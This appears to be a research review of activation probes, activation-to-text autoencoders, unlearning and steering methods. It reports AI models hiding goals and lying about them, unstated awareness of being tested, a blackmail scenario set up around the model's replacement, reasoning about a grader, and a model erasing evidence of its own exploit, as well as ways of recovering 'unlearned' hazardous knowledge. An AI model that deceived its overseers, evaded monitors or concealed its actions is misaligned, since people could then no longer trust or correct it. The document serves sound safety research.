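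Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, targeted a narrower category, statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. They built 163,016 training transcripts in which the text itself shows whether a statement is believed to be false. In one type, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no.

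To monitor an agent, researchers pause after each action and add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "No." in one run and "Yes." in another. The suspicion score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two runs. Burns and colleagues used the same kind of yes-no pair in 2022, without labels. Some of the new probes are small transformers that read six layers and many tokens at once.

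Hollinsworth and colleagues tested agents that had secret instructions to do something harmful alongside their main task. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider when false alarms were held to 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the language model Kimi K3 did. They set that threshold on the test data, so results in deployment would probably be somewhat worse.

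The harder test used eight models trained to hide a goal and deny having it, where a reader can't detect the lie from the transcript. Seven came from Cooney's study, in which activation detectors had done badly. The new probes reached 90.4% to 99.7% on five of the models, 81% and 83% on two, and 63% on the last. One model behaved normally for free users, so the same denial was arguably honest to them but a lie to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the lies to business customers and flagged 2% of the denials to free users.

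These results answer much of Cooney's objection, but reading the activations may not have been necessary. Asking the hidden-goal models whether they had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", gave a median AUROC of 91.3%, about the same as the probe's 90.8%. A model with a stronger motive to hide its goal might answer less honestly.

A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates a monitor needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a linear probe for falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless turns. The probe also read one model's activations as it processed another model's transcripts, so it measured how the reading model represented the text, not what the agent represented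 when it acted.

### Probes on deployed models

Companies have used probes for an easier task, recognising harmful requests from users, which people can label from the text without knowing what the model believes. Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model computes anyway. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate language models to screen conversations, which added 23.7% to the computation and raised refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In the production system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a linear probe does the first screening and a combination of classifiers that needs more computation does the second.

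Google DeepMind has published more detail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed on Gemini. They compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge:

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
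| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms on ordinary very long requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, very long requests | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks that a model had disguised as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

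The linear probe fails on long requests because it averages its score over all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 6 and the other 99,900 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless text. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the harmful passage stands out. Before averaging, it passes each activation through a small neural network, which makes it very different from a single reading vector.

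The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, fewer than 10%, to Gemini. This made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

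These are useful monitors, but they classify what the user wants. Zou and colleagues had hoped to read the model's own states, which the contrast method still struggles to do. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), directions from contrast prompts detected unstated awareness of being tested about as well as chance, with median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56. The best of ten probes reached 0.661.

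### Turning activations into text

A probe can answer only the question that its developer thought to ask. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question. It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

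‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This objective does not require readable text, and some early runs degenerated into gibberish from which the activations could still be reconstructed well. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the passages that produced the activations. They measured success by the share of variance the reconstruction explained. For example, if the activations' average squared distance is 0.5 from their mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Training on the summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gave 0.6 to 0.8.

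### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions showed the model representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and then found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language.

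In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graphs also showed that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the calculator's did.

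The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. It declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this more widely, the researchers generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were also flagged, and both were about designing evaluations.

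Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use, rose and fell when they steered the model towards and away from test awareness, and stayed level or fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but not relying on its absolute values. Across the whole blackmail test, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words did, apparently because the randomly sampled tokens were rarely near the relevant passage.

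The method also combines reading with control again. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

### Whether the descriptions are true

The descriptions often contain false details, such as a named king who does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

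Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective allows a text to contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does, as a nickname can identify a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system of this kind whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

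*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives direct evidence that better reconstructions do not always come with more useful descriptions. On an open Qwen model with 8 billion weights, longer training kept improving the reconstructions. The descriptions became more useful at first, but then less useful for dating old books and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer. Rewarding true claims for a short period at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, while rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

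The descriptions still improve on the reading vectors of 2023 in one respect, because they can include ideas that nobody would have thought to build a vector for, such as "this user is secretly Russian". Anthropic has continued to use them in audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that the descriptions exposed unstated reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers also applied them to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that had removed evidence of its own exploit, and the descriptions characterized the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

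The method is slow for monitoring, though. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Its descriptions are also hard to check, because readers can compare claims about the passage with the passage itself but can't do the same for claims about what the model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

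Text descriptions of activations also seem to reveal little about why a model acted as it did. Bazzani and Mossing gave their Qwen model questions with a misleading hint and tested whether the descriptions could show which wrong answers the hint had caused. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done without the hint.

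## Training-time methods since late 2023: changing the weights to move the activations

Steering has to be applied every time the model runs, and anyone with a copy of the model can leave it out. LoRRA, from the 2023 representation engineering paper, instead trains the change into the weights, using a loss that measures how far the activations are from a target.

A loss on activations can use any target, even one that represents nothing. In 2024 researchers tried other targets, first to make models forget dangerous knowledge and then to stop them from producing harmful text.

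### A random target for hazardous text

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove from a model the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, while keeping everything else. To test for that knowledge, they assembled 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. These cover material close to the most dangerous facts but leave out the facts themselves, so that publishing the questions would not help an attacker.

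Their method, which they first called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, is now usually called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It needs a set of hazardous texts and a set of harmless ones. Let h be the activation of the model in training, h₀ the activation of a frozen copy on the same text, u a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed, and c a large constant. Training reduces

‖h − cu‖² on hazardous text, plus λ‖h − h₀‖² on harmless text

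where λ sets how much the harmless text counts. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8), c is 10, and a hazardous passage gives the activation (2, 1). The target is (6, 8), so the first term is 4² + 7² = 65, and training moves the activation towards (6, 8). Every hazardous passage has the same target, so the later layers increasingly receive the same meaningless vector whatever the passage is about. If a harmless passage gives (2, 1), the second term is 0 as long as the activation stays there.

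On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU cut accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Random guessing would score 25% on either set. Average accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it fell more in related subjects such as virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this lack of precision to RMU's training target, which pushes all of a text's features in the same direction even though the model stores harmful and harmless knowledge in overlapping parts of activation space.

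Li and colleagues also reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks could recover the unlearned knowledge.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024), from the security company Gray Swan AI, applied a similar idea to harmful output of any kind. Attackers keep finding new prompts that get past a model's refusals. Zou and colleagues reasoned that all of these prompts must eventually lead the model into the internal states that produce harmful text, so they trained the model to leave those states.

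They tried RMU's random target but found that the constant c needed a lot of tuning. Their preferred loss, called representation rerouting, has no target point. It only asks that the new activation on harmful text be at right angles to the old one:

max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text, and ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text

If the old activation is (2, 1), the cosine starts at 1 because the new activation is identical to the old one. The cosine falls to 0 when the new activation is at right angles to the old one, as (−1, 2) is. The maximum stops training from pushing the new activation further, towards the opposite of the old one. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text term, then shifts the balance until both terms count equally at the end.

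The choice of training text mattered as much as the formula. A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that Zou and colleagues wanted to change, so they trained on harmful replies with the requests removed. They also added refusals to the texts on which the model's activations should stay the same, because otherwise the training could damage its ability to refuse.

They tested two open chat models on harmful requests with no attack and under nine kinds of attack. The first column of numbers averages all ten conditions. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, and the last column averages several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

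| Model | Complied with harmful requests | MT-Bench | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, trained against one attack | 31.7% | 6.00 | 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 68.3 |

One of the attacks used representation engineering. Under it, the original Llama model complied 91.2% of the time and the protected model 8.7%. Protection hardly changed the model's general scores, whereas training against a specific attack lowered them noticeably.

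Later evaluations, including *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024), found that the original tests had overstated the robustness of some of these defences.

### Hidden knowledge

Unlearning is meant to be safer than refusal, because a model that has lost a fact can't reveal it under any attack. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared public models neuron by neuron before and after unlearning, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

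According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark. In the standard test, where a model answers A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

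They found that the knowledge stayed hidden in two main ways. Some methods created something like a backdoor, so that text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance that scrambled the later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test seemed to work like this. Others let the computation proceed almost to the answer and suppressed it near the output, by making neurons that are active on all text fire 3 to 50 or more times as strongly.

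Small changes to the models partly reversed unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the correct answers rank first again. For two of the methods, Shone and Dunlap removed the single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions, using the same operation that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used to remove a concept from word embeddings. This raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

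RMU's loss could lead to such hiding because it rewards a model for producing a meaningless activation on hazardous text, whether or not the facts remain in the weights. A model can lower the loss by recognising hazardous text and adding a large vector. Gonen and Goldberg had found a similar weakness in debiased word embeddings.

Hiding an answer gives some protection against attackers who can only send a model text, but much less against those who can also train it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other deleted facts, which nobody could have inferred from the first ones. Even the protection against text is uncertain. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which, on standard tests,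 models appeared to have forgotten information, but not when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

### Training the edit instead of the weights

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues introduced in April 2024, reverses LoRRA's arrangement. LoRRA changes the weights and uses a loss on the activations. ReFT leaves the weights frozen, learns an edit to the activations, and uses the ordinary loss on the model's output. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation h with

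h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a small matrix whose rows are orthogonal unit vectors, and Rh gives the components of the activation h along them. Wh + b computes new components from h. The edit replaces the old components with the new ones and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

With one direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) scores 2. If Wh + b is 5, the edit adds (5 − 2)v and gives (3.8, 3.4), as adding 3v did in the first section. If Wh + b is also 5 for an activation that already scores 5, the edit does not change it. A steering vector would add 3v to both. LoReFT can do the same or adapt the edit to the input.

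Wu, Arora and colleagues applied the edits at only a few positions at the beginning and end of the prompt. Their method, LoReFT, needed 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA adapters. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 74.7% for LoRA, but 42.6% on four arithmetic tests, where LoRA scored 46.9%. They suspected that the edits have less effect as the answer gets longer, and arithmetic answers include several steps of working. LoReFT came second to prompting in AxBench.

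Christopher Ackerman's representation tuning, also from 2024, is closer to LoRRA. Ackerman found a direction v for honesty in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, checked that adding it made answers more honest, and then trained the direction into the weights. In outline, the loss is

L = (loss on the words) − λ cos(h, v)

This loss specifies only the direction of each activation, whereas LoRRA's specifies a target point. The activations (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both have a cosine similarity of 1 with v = (0.6, 0.8), so the loss does not reward the unusually long activations that strong steering produces. The other loss term keeps the text close to normal examples.

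Tuning changed the model's answers more than steering at run time did. The tuned model also generalised better to new questions than a model trained on the words alone. The experiment covered one model and one concept, so it shows that the combination can work but not how often it does.

### Steering towards a trait to avoid learning it

Fine-tuning can unintentionally change a model's character. For example, training on flawed answers to mathematics problems can make a model more likely to express malice. In July 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, used persona vectors to detect and limit such changes.

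To make a persona vector, a researcher gives a language model a trait's name and a short description. The language model then writes questions and pairs of opposite system prompts, such as one that asks for malicious answers and one that asks for helpful ones. The vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations on answers that show the trait and on answers that don't. Chen and colleagues worked mainly with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

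"Persona Vectors" (2025) fine-tuned models on a range of datasets and measured how far each model's activations had moved along the vector for each trait. The shift correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait the model then showed, so a developer can use it as a warning.

One remedy is to subtract the vector whenever the finished model runs, which reduced the traits but also lowered MMLU scores. The other, called preventative steering, adds the vector for the unwanted trait only during training.

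A simplified case shows why this can help. Suppose a model's score along the vector for evil is s = 2, and it would fit the training text best with a score of 5. If a is the amount that steering adds, let the loss be

(s + a − 5)²

Without steering, the slope of the loss at s = 2 is 2(2 − 5) = −6, so training changes the weights to raise the score. With a = 3, steering already brings the score to 5, the value that best fits the text, so the slope is 0 and the loss doesn't push the weights in that direction. The model can still learn everything else in the data. When training ends and the steering stops, the score is still 2. Anthropic compared the method to a vaccine.

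Preventative steering limited the traits and preserved MMLU accuracy better than subtracting the vector afterwards. Steering at a single layer did not always prevent a trait that the dataset was designed to teach, but steering at many layers kept the trait close to its original level. The method only covers traits that someone has anticipated and extracted a vector for.

### Weight edits that act as steering

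The methods so far use vectors to decide how to change the weights, but a direction can also be found in the weights themselves. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning a model twice on small datasets, once to show a behaviour (giving weights θ₊) and once to show its opposite (θ₋). The difference θ₊ − θ₋ serves as the direction, since the original weights cancel. Researchers have added such directions to a model's weights, or subtracted them, to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment.

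In 2026 researchers also found that some weight changes worked as steering, though nobody had designed them to. The best-known case is GPT-6 Astra's edit of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 7.9% to 48.1%. ZhiW and colleagues showed that the edit steers the model with a strength that depends on the context.

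*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes a small model that repeated itself so often that 93% of its answers on MATH-500 hit the length limit. Astra computed the direction v for looping as a difference of means from four pairs of short texts.

Each column of an MLP's last weight matrix is the fixed vector that one neuron adds to the stream. Astra changed each selected column w to

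w − α(w · v)v

With α = 1, this is the removal operation, applied to a column of weights instead of an activation, and the column no longer pushes towards looping. With α = 6, a column that had a score of 2 along v gets a score of −10, so it pushes away from looping whenever its neuron fires. Astra tried several versions at two layers:

| Edit | Accuracy on training problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
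| A random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| The 64 columns per layer that add most to looping, α = 6 | 55% |

Astra took 15 minutes to find the direction and about eight hours to choose the columns and strength. Barry replaced that second step with a standard optimisation for a strong push on tokens inside a loop and almost none on other tokens. It matched Astra's result on MATH-500 (51.7% against 50.9%) while changing an eighth as many weights.

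Barry also computed a direction without Astra, by running a simple repetition detector on the model's own answers, and got 47.8%. ZhiW and colleagues had found that real answers worked much worse as a source than invented texts, so how well real answers work may depend heavily on which of their tokens are averaged.

Ordinary training can have an even simpler effect, which is to add nearly the same vector to the activations at every token. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 of the same model's weights, choosing those with the largest gradients. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. The largest gradients fell on one channel in each of the first three layers, the one whose value changes least from token to token. If such a channel is always close to 10 and training adds (0.1, 0.2) to the weights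 it multiplies, the layer's output shifts by about (1, 2) at every token, just as it would with a steering vector. When Syed left the weights unchanged and added three fixed vectors to the activations, the model did as well as with an edit confined to those channels.

Astra's and Syed's edits improved the model in partly different ways. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model scored 52.1% using Astra's edit alone and 62.2% when a half-strength version of Syed's was added.

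These gains come from removing an obstacle, the model's tendency to loop. When Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a Gemma model that rarely loops, Astra could not meaningfully improve the model's mathematics. The example therefore provides little evidence about whether steering-like edits can add an ability that a model lacks.

### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning can also install a steering vector through seemingly unrelated data. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, a "teacher" model with a preference, such as a love of owls, writes sequences of numbers. A "student" that starts as a copy of the same model acquires the preference by training on the numbers, even though a filter has removed any reference to it.

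Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this with two differences of means. They gave the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 a system prompt such as "You love cats." The teacher vector is the average change in activations when this prompt replaces a neutral one. The student vector is the average change caused by fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers, measured with a neutral prompt before and after. The student vector became more aligned with the teacher vector as training went on. There was almost no alignment (a cosine of about 0.1) in students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

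Blank and colleagues then tested whether the vectors were responsible:

- Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated the effect on the student, even though the prompt about cats was still there.
- Steering a model with the teacher vector, with no prompt about cats, produced numbers that passed on the preference.
- Adding the student vector to the original model made it express the preference more often.
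- Resetting the student's activations along its vector to their original values removed more than half of the preference.

In their explanation, adding a cat vector makes the model more likely to write about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changed numbers. The student can predict these numbers better if its activations shift along the same vector, so training produces that shift, and the interest in cats comes with it. In a different model, the cat vector has different side effects on numbers, which would explain why the preference rarely passes between unrelated models.

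The explanation also predicts which preferences students will learn. Across 16 animals, students usually learned the preferences whose vectors steered the original model well (rank correlation 0.75). Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not steer the model, and students did not learn those preferences.

Blank and colleagues found that adding the student vector did not reproduce the full effect of fine-tuning. The effect appeared only when they trained small adapters and used an optimiser that scales each weight's updates separately. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the weak but consistent signal along the vector.

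*Subliminal Steering* (2026) biases the teacher model with a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. This passes the bias on to the student more strongly, though the strength varies between training runs.

Preferences may be an especially easy case. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also pick up abilities from a teacher, and that a single vector does not fully account for these. In a counting task where the teacher had trained only on counts up to 10, a student that had learned subliminally was right on 11.1% of counts from 11 to 15, compared with 0.1% for the original model. The best single-layer steering vector, trained directly on the task, scored 0.0%.
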